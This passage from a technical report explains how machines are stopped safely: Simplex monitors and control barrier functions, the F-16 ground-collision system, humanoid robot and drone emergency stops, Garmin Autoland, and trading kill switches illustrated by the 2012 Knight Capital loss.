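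Engineers can also calculate the recoverable set in advance and have the monitor look up each state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this needs less computing while the machine runs, but that the advance calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, though its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go.

The fallback is usually simple enough to verify in full, but Hobbs and colleagues also describe designs in which it is as opaque as the main controller. In those designs, the monitor checks each escape plan the fallback proposes, and if a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In either case, engineers can update the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, which is the architecture's main advantage for software that changes every few weeks.

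### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. *Control barrier functions* allow earlier and milder intervention. The designer finds a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ is positive, so the margin h may shrink quickly when it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's command.

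For the car on the dry road, ignoring the reaction delay, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance. If u is the commanded acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ a × (γh/v − 1)

With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter lets the car accelerate at up to 1.9 m/s² when it is 80 metres away. At 60 metres, it requires braking at 1.6 m/s² or harder, and at 40 metres, 5.0 m/s² or harder. At 29 metres, where h is zero, it requires full braking. A car that obeys the filter slows down earlier, so it seldom needs the hardest braking. This also helps it stay within the gentle braking that regulators want. Doubling γ would make the filter intervene later and more sharply. At 60 metres, the car could still accelerate at 3.7 m/s².

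Finding h is the hard part. It cannot be distance alone, because a command changes the car's acceleration at once but its position only later. The filter also needs a fallback for when no permitted command exists, for instance after a gust has pushed a drone out of its safe set.

Researchers disagree about whether these filters eliminate chatter, the rapid switching between controllers that Simplex can produce. Hobbs and colleagues write that they do, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of safety filters. The smoothness that Hobbs and colleagues describe follows from the mathematical model, and a real controller with noisy sensors and discrete time steps may well lose it. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex with several fallbacks to choose from, because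 a single fallback with a small recoverable set would interrupt the main controller too often.

### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

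Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex system whose main controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. Its only fallback on the F-16 is a roll followed by a 5g pull. Pilots know this manoeuvre from their training, which helped them trust the system.

The developers had to decide how late the automatic pull-up should begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 325 metres of altitude in 1.5 seconds.

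Preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of requirements was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that put safety first but kept interrupting them.

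*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli arm said it had saved at least that many and announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reported that the US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft.

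The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory helped develop the system, and the 98% describes what it should be able to do. The system has also saved pilots in practice, but a fuller record would compare those saves with the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly. Still, an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive, so at least some of the saves are hard to dispute.

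Auto GCAS provides only limited evidence about other machines. It contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and its main controller is a trained pilot who rarely flies toward the ground. A learned controller might approach the edge of the recoverable set many times an hour, and the monitor would have to respond correctly each time.

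Auto GCAS also performs only the first of the two tasks, avoiding the ground. It returns control as soon as the path ahead is clear, and it cannot land. The student regained consciousness during the recovery. If a pilot never woke, the system might pull the jet up repeatedly, but only until the fuel ran out.

### How the protection itself fails

A monitor can miss the same things as the main controller. If Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes because their software failed to detect the signs, a monitor using the same sign recognition would have approved the commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap. Auto GCAS is independent in this way because a pilot's disorientation does not affect its map or navigation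 unit. A monitor that is itself a learned model, like some for humanoid robots, can have its own blind spots.

Bad data can also make a fallback cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore runs hardware and software checks on itself. More generally, a monitor can check that each component is still sending signals and that the values are plausible.

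False alarms are a problem even when each check is very unlikely to raise one. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the machine will have one about every 28 hours. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. On a motorway, a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

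Larger safety margins cause more false alarms. If the car in the braking example always assumed a wet road, it would brake for obstacles 61 metres away instead of 39, including many that would have moved in time. Measuring the friction would help more than a larger margin, because the car could then brake early only when the road is slippery.

Rapid switching happens when the monitor returns control to the main controller too soon. The fallback brakes for a moment, the state becomes acceptable, the main controller accelerates, and the fallback brakes again. This wears out brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. Designers can prevent it by keeping the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as a much larger margin or approval from a person. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists rules for returning control among the requirements for safe switching, along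 with enough lead time for sensing and switching delays.

Fallbacks can also conflict. A drone with one monitor for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding a no-fly zone might climb over a hill and enter the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a network of monitors that handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if this breaks a less critical rule.

Finally, a fallback that nobody has used may not work. Suppose a car's backup brake fails silently once every 10,000 hours on average. If the car tests the brake every 8 hours, it is out of order about 0.04% of the time. Without tests, it is out of order an average of 21% of the time over the first 5,000 hours. Testing the brake shows that it works, but not that the whole fallback can handle a real failure. To check that, engineers can cause faults on purpose. Jäger and colleagues did this with a Simplex system for mobile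 robots, and it remained safe.

### Remote driving only where the car could stop by itself

A remotely driven car relies on mobile networks that its manufacturer does not control. Operators mostly choose where to drive based on connection quality, but even redundant networks cannot guarantee a good connection. In the May 2026 proposal described earlier, Brettin and colleagues therefore base permission to drive on the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car would have to stay inside the recoverable set of a fallback that needs no connection.

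Their example is a car on a highway with an 80 km/h speed limit. Its own software can drive only in dry weather. When it rains, a remote driver may take over, because the stopping system can handle rain. Nothing on the car can handle snow, so the authorities might permit it on that highway in summer but not in winter. If it snowed in summer, the car could still stop as the snow began.

The rule would supplement Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles, which requires a function for the minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how it must work. However, the rule conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as part of the automated driving system and rules out a dedicated one.

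Brettin and colleagues concede that their stopping system would amount to level 4 automation, since no driver can take over when the link fails. This is a serious drawback, because companies often turn to remote driving where they lack such automation. The stopping system would not have to drive the whole route, but it would still have to recognise workers and barriers among the roadworks.

Under the proposal, companies would also not have to certify the connection as a safety-critical part. One of the paper's four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars and would benefit from this change, although the limits on where such cars may go would also apply to Vay. The paper relies on definitions and an example, and does not test a stopping system.

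Its limits would also be hard to apply in borderline conditions. A car might not detect that it had left the permitted conditions, or might move in and out of them repeatedly if, say, the humidity hovered around a fixed threshold. A release condition like the one for Simplex switches would reduce the second problem.

Permission by weather and road type is also coarse, because a car's recoverable set changes from second to second. On a road that qualifies, a lorry alongside can block the way to the shoulder just as the link drops. An onboard monitor could check for this continuously. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) describes a controller that keeps at least a chosen number of safe destinations within reach throughout a manoeuvre. With that number set to two, a remotely driven car could still reach an acceptable stopping place if a lorry blocked the shoulder.

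## Robots and aircraft that need control in order to stop

Unlike a parked car, which stays put with everything switched off, a two-legged robot or a drone falls if its motors lose power, so it needs a working controller even to stop. Several humanoid robots on sale nevertheless have an emergency stop that cuts the power or lets the joints go soft.

### Why a walking robot cannot simply freeze

A robot can stand still only while its centre of mass is above its support area, the patch of floor that its feet cover and enclose. Even then, its joints must correct every small sway. When people walk, their centre of mass is outside the support area most of the time, according to *Bilateral temporal control determines mediolateral margins of stability*. A walker continually falls a little and catches itself with the next step, so a robot that locks its joints in mid-stride topples.

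Momentum determines where that next step has to land. In 2006, Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, calculated where a moving biped must put its foot to come to a complete stop. Their simplest model treats the body as a single mass that moves at speed v and constant height z on a weightless leg. The foot must then go a distance

x = v √(z/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If this "capture point" is already under the robot's feet, it can stop without stepping. If the point is out of the leg's reach, the robot needs at least two steps, and may not be able to stop at all.

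MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* lists the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at 35 kg and 1.27 metres tall. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.7 metres up and its toes reach 10 cm ahead of it. The robot can then stop without taking a step only if it is moving slower than 0.37 m/s, a slow shuffle. At 1 m/s, the capture point, where it would have to step to stop, is 27 cm ahead of its centre of mass. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the capture point is 53 cm ahead.

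The step also has to be quick. Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, use the same model to show that the distance from the supporting foot to the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωt), with ω = √(g/z). In the G1 example, it doubles every 0.19 seconds. The largest distance from which the robot can still stop within N steps is

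d_N = e^(−ωT) × (l + d_(N−1)), with d_0 = 0

where l is the longest step the robot can take and T is the time a step lasts. If l is 40 cm and T is 0.3 seconds, the limit is 13 cm for one step and 17 cm for two. It never exceeds 19 cm, however many steps the robot takes. Real robots can do somewhat better because their feet have length, and because swinging the arms or bending the trunk helps to control momentum.

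Kyriakopoulos and colleagues built a planner that keeps the robot within these limits while avoiding obstacles. In simulation, when a door the planner had assumed was open turned out to be closed, the robot slowed down and stepped in place rather than standing still.

### Standing, kneeling or lying down

The G1's emergency stop puts the robot into "damping mode", in which it slowly falls to the ground. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* tells users of its X2 humanoid to go straight to zero torque in an emergency, which leaves the joints limp. UBTECH's *Precautions* tells users to first press a remote-control button that freezes every joint, after which someone has to keep a standing robot from falling. If that fails, the user has to approach the out-of-control robot and press a power cut-off button on its back, which will probably make it fall.

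If the G1's centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules, some 130 times the energy that the robot arm in the earlier example put into a person's chest at its permitted speed. Only part of that energy would go into a person, and damped joints absorb some of it, but the robot could land on anybody within about 1.3 metres. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) coded 126 hazardous events from papers, company reports and online videos. The most common type, with 18 cases, was a robot falling onto a person, and another six involved stopping or restarting. Somebody chose to publish or film these events, so they show what can happen but not how often people get hurt.

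A designer has roughly five end states to choose from:

| End state | Needed to get there | Needed to stay there | Effect on people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Balance, and often a step | Power, sensors and balance software | Takes up little floor, but can still fall, perhaps on someone who has come to help |
| Kneeling or sitting | Balance for several seconds, and clear floor or a seat | Nothing, if the posture is stable without power | Has less far to fall, but folding legs can trap hands and feet |
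| Lying down under control | The most time and floor space | Nothing | Cannot fall further, but may press on someone or trip them |
| Sinking with damped joints | Joints that resist motion | Nothing | Falls slowly, in a direction nobody has chosen |
| Collapsing with limp joints | Nothing | Nothing | Falls faster, with little to absorb the energy |

Standing is usually the best first goal, because a robot can reach it in about a second and can do so even in a narrow aisle. But it is a poor long-term state, because the battery will run down. The G1's battery lasts about two hours, and UBTECH warns that its robot may fall when a low battery shuts it down. After stopping safely, a robot should therefore sit or kneel as soon as the floor around it is clear, and only then switch off.

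Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers two stop commands for Spot, a four-legged robot. One cuts power at once, and the other makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. The company recommends the second where possible because, as its *Robot Services* explains, a sudden power cut makes the robot drop. Sitting is relatively easy for Spot, which is low and has four feet on the ground. Legged robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of its RBQ robot to allow up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes.

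According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, had an external safety controller and would fall if it lost contact with that controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which ends with the power off, so Digit has to finish in a posture it can hold without power.

### The part that nobody can certify yet

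A safety engineer can easily find out how often an ordinary machine's stop will fail. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an example from their employer, Siemens, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The pair fails dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. A humanoid has no such switches in its safety chain because its balance software has to stop it, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

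Ding and colleagues measured how long a G1 robot takes to stop in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a certified controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. It takes longest if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, because it generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

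The estimated worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at the standard's assumed 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres, more than the shorter side of the cell. This estimate assumes the radio link is working. If the link fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 metres. A robot walking towards the curtain needs still more distance.

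They also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, it came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare stopping a humanoid in a standing position to a category 1 stop, but the power stays on while the robot stands, which makes it a category 2 stop. The machinery standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so a humanoid that remains standing under power may fail to comply even if standing is the safest thing it can do.

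### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to deal with such conflicts. It covers industrial robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to BSI's summary of the proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these machines, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.

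In June 2025, ISO had only a working draft. By June 2026, it listed a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation within the committee had begun. National standards bodies usually vote on a later draft before ISO publishes a standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the project that started in January 2026.

The standard will leave large gaps even when it is finished. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part will cover how factories install and use the robots.

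China may move faster on robots outside factories. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. 周 and 张 (2026) reported this for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so the standards are some way off.

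### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid's emergency stop may succeed at one moment and fail half a second later. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to tell the difference. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, published the method in March 2026 under the name PRISM. The network estimates

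V(x) = probability that a stop begun in state x reaches a stable stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way

This is a reach-avoid problem with a fixed fallback and a partly random outcome. A state x counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α.

The researchers had a G1 take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. To label a state from one of these runs, they recreated it in a simulator, ran the stop from there and recorded whether it succeeded. On a real robot, they would have had to return it to the same mid-stride position each time, and failed stops would have damaged it.

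Most states are easy to classify, so labelling them all equally wastes effort. PRISM starts with three runs and trains a first version of the network. It then finds the regions where the network makes its largest errors, adds three new runs, and samples those regions densely and the rest sparsely. After 17 rounds of this, it has used 54 runs. Sun and colleagues compared it with networks trained on evenly spaced samples:

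| Test | Sampling | Runs | Training samples | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

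In simulation, PRISM nearly matched the largest network with about 40% fewer samples. It also beat the network trained on a similar number of samples, but those samples came from only 30 runs, so some of PRISM's advantage may come from training on more varied runs. A fairer test would have trained the comparison network on about 7,300 evenly spaced samples from all 54 runs.

The real-robot results are weaker evidence. PRISM correctly flagged the most unsafe states but also raised the most false alarms, so it may simply have flagged states more readily, and a stricter threshold could have had a similar effect on the other networks. The test used only five runs. The states came from a physical robot, but the labels for which were unsafe still came from the simulator, so the 94.1% measures agreement with the simulator. Nobody knows how many of those stops would have failed on a real floor.

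A change of floor can make a network worse at identifying unsafe states. When the researchers tested a network in simulation with friction raised beyond its usual range, the share of unsafe states it identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Extra grip can make a robot tip, because a foot that cannot slip a little turns the body's forward motion into a tipping motion. The network had not learned this effect. A robot moved from polished concrete to rubber matting could have the same problem.

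The stop itself often failed in the study. About 28% of the evenly sampled simulated states were unsafe, as were 35% of those from the real robot, although Sun and colleagues describe such failures as rare. In most of the simulated failures, the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something. The fallback moves the arms to a set position without knowing where the conveyor is. Teaching it to avoid the conveyor might prevent more accidents than a better monitor would, and the researchers suggest using the failures they found to improve the fallback.

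What the robot does with the prediction also matters. Sun and colleagues propose triggering a stop whenever the estimate falls below α. But if the robot is reaching over the conveyor and a stop would drive its arm into the frame, it may be safer to finish the movement and stop a second later. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, a September 2026 paper, proposes switching to damping when a proper stop is unlikely to work. The robot would still go down, but more gently than if it lost its balance halfway through a stop.

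### The claim to meet SIL 2

Sun and colleagues wrongly claim that their monitor can meet safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four grades of reliability for safety functions. They reason that a strict threshold lets the monitor identify more than 99% of unsafe states.

The 99% probably comes from the SIL 2 rule for safety functions needed no more than about once a year, which must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions. For functions in frequent use, SIL 2 instead requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At its strictest threshold, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states. If a robot depended on the monitor's warning once an hour, and each warning failed independently at that rate, there would be 0.0062 dangerous failures an hour, which is 6,200 times the limit.

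Even a perfect classifier would not be enough to meet SIL 2, which applies to the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer, the balance software and the motors. Any of these can fail while the prediction is right. To demonstrate the SIL 2 rate by testing alone, engineers would need roughly three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PRISM, wrote five months later that a learned monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

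The strict threshold would also make the robot nearly useless. It classified only 62% of safe states as safe, so the robot would keep stopping needlessly, and each stop is another chance to fall or hit something.

There is a further trap for anyone who tries to use these results. By the paper's definition, raising α should make the monitor more cautious, since a state then needs a higher chance of success to pass. The published results run the other way:

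| Threshold α | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

The most likely explanation is that the network's score measures danger rather than safety, as it does in one of the paper's graphs. If so, an engineer who trusted the definition and raised α to be careful would miss more unsafe states. The paper also gives its best result as 99.73% in the text but 99.38% in the table. Neither error changes the overall conclusion, but both would need correcting before anyone based a safety case on the paper.

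### What a drone does when it loses its link

A multirotor drone, like a standing humanoid, stays up only while its motors and controller work. When it loses contact with its pilot, it can hover, fly home, land where it is or cut its motors. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the operator choose among these in advance.

Hovering makes sense for the first few seconds, since many links come back by themselves. After that, it only drains the battery. Flying home brings the drone to a place that the pilot has presumably checked, but it requires a position fix, a clear route and enough energy. With airspeed v, headwind w, distance D, height h and descent speed u, the drone needs

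t = D / (v − w) + h / u

Suppose a drone is 2 km away and 100 metres up, flies at 15 m/s and descends at 3 m/s. In still air, it needs about 2.8 minutes to get home and land. Against a 10 m/s headwind, it needs 7.2 minutes. The same wind would have carried it out in only 80 seconds, so a pilot who judged the return by the outward flight would badly underestimate the time needed. The drone has to keep recalculating this time as it flies and turn back while its battery can still last longer than that.

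If the drone cannot get home, the next choice is to land at once, which takes 33 seconds from 100 metres. Landing at once is fine over a field, but over a motorway or a crowd the drone should first use its remaining energy to reach emptier ground. If it has no camera that can recognise people, it has to rely on landing sites that the operator chose before the flight.

Cutting the motors is a drone's passive stop, and in flight it is usually the worst option. A 2 kg drone that loses power at a height of 50 metres while flying at 15 m/s falls for about 3.2 seconds, travels 48 metres forward and hits the ground with roughly 1,200 joules, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that slows the fall to 5 m/s removes nearly all of that energy, but in a 10 m/s wind the drone then drifts about 100 metres. An operator might still cut the motors if the drone were heading for an airport and ignoring every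 other command. Once the drone is on the ground, the motors should stop immediately, because spinning propellers can cut anyone who picks it up.

### A light aircraft that lands itself

Unlike the fighter jet's collision-avoidance system, Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft and bring it to a stop. US regulators first approved the system in 2020.

A passenger can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot seems unable to respond. It picks an airport based on distance, fuel, terrain, weather and runway length. It then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Autoland cannot follow instructions from air traffic controllers, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way. The stopped aircraft then blocks the runway, which is acceptable for one emergency but would not be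 for ten at the same airport.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Autoland engaged automatically when the pressure fell too low. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

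Its automated radio calls had wrongly reported an incapacitated pilot, but the mistake did no harm because the right response was the same. The landing shows that the system can handle a real flight from start to finish in bad weather. But it is a single case, and two people on board could have taken over. Autoland also needs a working engine and flight controls, so it protects far better against the loss of the pilot than against equipment failure.

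## Stopping a trading program and dealing with its open positions

A firm that switches off a trading program still has to decide what to do with the program's open positions. These include any shares the program sold short (sold without owning them), which the firm still owes. Stopping the program therefore doesn't remove the firm's risk in the way that landing removes an aircraft's risk of falling.

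### Four things that "stop" can mean

| Act | What it ends | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | The program's ability to add trades | A gate between the program and the market | Resting orders and the position |
| Cancel resting orders, which wait at an exchange for someone to accept their price | Trades that other people could still trigger | A link to every exchange and a list of orders | The position |
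| Hedge the position | Part of the exposure to price changes | A market link, a correct record of the position and a related asset to trade | The position, the hedge and any mismatch between them |
| Sell the position, or buy back what was sold short | The exposure itself | All of that except the related asset, plus willing buyers or sellers | The cost of the trades |

A kill switch performs only the first two acts, which make up a passive stop. The last two are active fallbacks.

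EU law defines the switch more narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) governs firms that trade by algorithm. Its article on "kill functionality" requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, but does not mention new ones. A firm should block new orders first, because otherwise a faulty program can keep sending orders that the firm then has to cancel. Other articles cover stopping new orders. They require a firm to have arrangements for shutting a program down, and a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

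Cancelling every order can also remove useful ones. Suppose a program has bought too many shares and has a resting order to sell half of them at a good price. A kill switch that cancels all orders cancels that sell order too. The regulation allows for a more selective response, because it requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, confirms that a firm must be able to cancel "any or all" of its outstanding orders.

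*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to cancel a member firm's unexecuted orders on request when the firm is technically unable to do so. An order may still execute before the cancellation arrives, so the firm needs an up-to-date record of its positions. Regulation 2017/589 requires it to check its own logs against those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms.

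The regulation is much less specific about open positions. A firm must have "alternative arrangements" for managing its outstanding orders and positions, and must be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading. After an alert, the firm's response may have to include "an orderly withdrawal from the market". The regulation does not specify when to hedge or how fast to sell, so each firm must decide.

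### Limits that apply before an order is sent

A firm has less to unwind if it blocks bad orders in the first place. The main US requirement is Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to a market. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must be reasonably designed to reject

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
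- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, judged one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer's trading program cannot raise its own. This matters more as such programs become more autonomous. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

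The EU regulation requires similar limits on price, value and volume, and adds a cap on the number of messages a firm may send. It also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Neither rule sets the size of the limits.

A control that counts every order towards a cap on total trading may reject the sale that would reduce the firm's position. A better control checks the position the firm would hold after the trade, and allows orders that bring it closer to zero. The EU regulation lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

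These requirements have changed little. As of late 2024, Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* listed no known changes to the version of the kill-switch article that took effect in January 2018, and supervisors were still applying the regulation in February 2026. In June 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed abolishing Rule 611, which protects the best quoted prices. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), the proposal includes a conforming amendment to Rule 15c3-5. Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges and similar venues, so its trading limits should not change.

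### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did the same job, with a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest it.

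In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, flagged orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

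Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the previous version, a common response to a bad update, but that version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. More parent orders then set off the same fault on those servers.

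Knight could have stopped the router by disconnecting it, without first diagnosing the fault. But it had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion of 74 others.

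Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up from the start, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

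Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### What an earlier halt would have saved

The SEC does not say how much of the $460 million loss came from the 45 minutes of trading and how much from the unwinding that followed. A rough estimate is possible if the position (the sum of what Knight owned and what it owed) grew at an even pace and the eventual loss was always about 7% of it.

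| Router halted after | Position left to unwind | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The true figures for an early halt were probably lower, because large positions usually cost more per dollar to build and unwind than small ones, and the attempted repair probably sped up the trading. An automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have taken effect within a second at the average pace, or within about eight seconds even if trading was ten times slower in the first minutes. An alert that takes five seconds, as the EU rules allow, would have come after about 7,400 trades at the average pace, and someone would still have had to respond to it.

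By the time the router stopped, a kill switch could not have recovered much. In 37 of the stocks, the price had moved more than 10% and Knight had accounted for over half the trading. If Knight's buying pushed a share from $10 to $11, and it paid $10.50 on average, it would lose almost 5% if the price returned to $10 when the buying ended, even without sending another order.

Knight then had to close both sides of the position. If all the stocks moved with the market, a 1% fall would have lost it about $35 million on the shares it owned and made it about $31.5 million on those it was short, so the two sides largely hedged each other. Selling everything it owned first would have left it with an unhedged short position of $3.15 billion, so it was safer to reduce both sides together.

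Knight could not leave its positions open for long, either, because trades then ordinarily settled in three business days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. By that deadline, Knight had to pay for the shares it had bought and deliver those it had sold short, which it had not arranged to borrow. The SEC also reports that Knight had "significant net capital problems". A firm may be able to tolerate an open position for an hour, but it cannot hold that position for a week if it cannot pay for it by the settlement date.

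### Holding or selling

Suppose a firm halts a faulty program and finds that it owns $100 million of one stock. The stock's daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily price change, is 2%. Investors trade $1 billion of the stock a day, so the position is 10% of daily volume.

If the firm holds the position, its risk grows with the square root of time, because random price changes partly cancel out. With 6.5 trading hours in a day, the risk over one hour is

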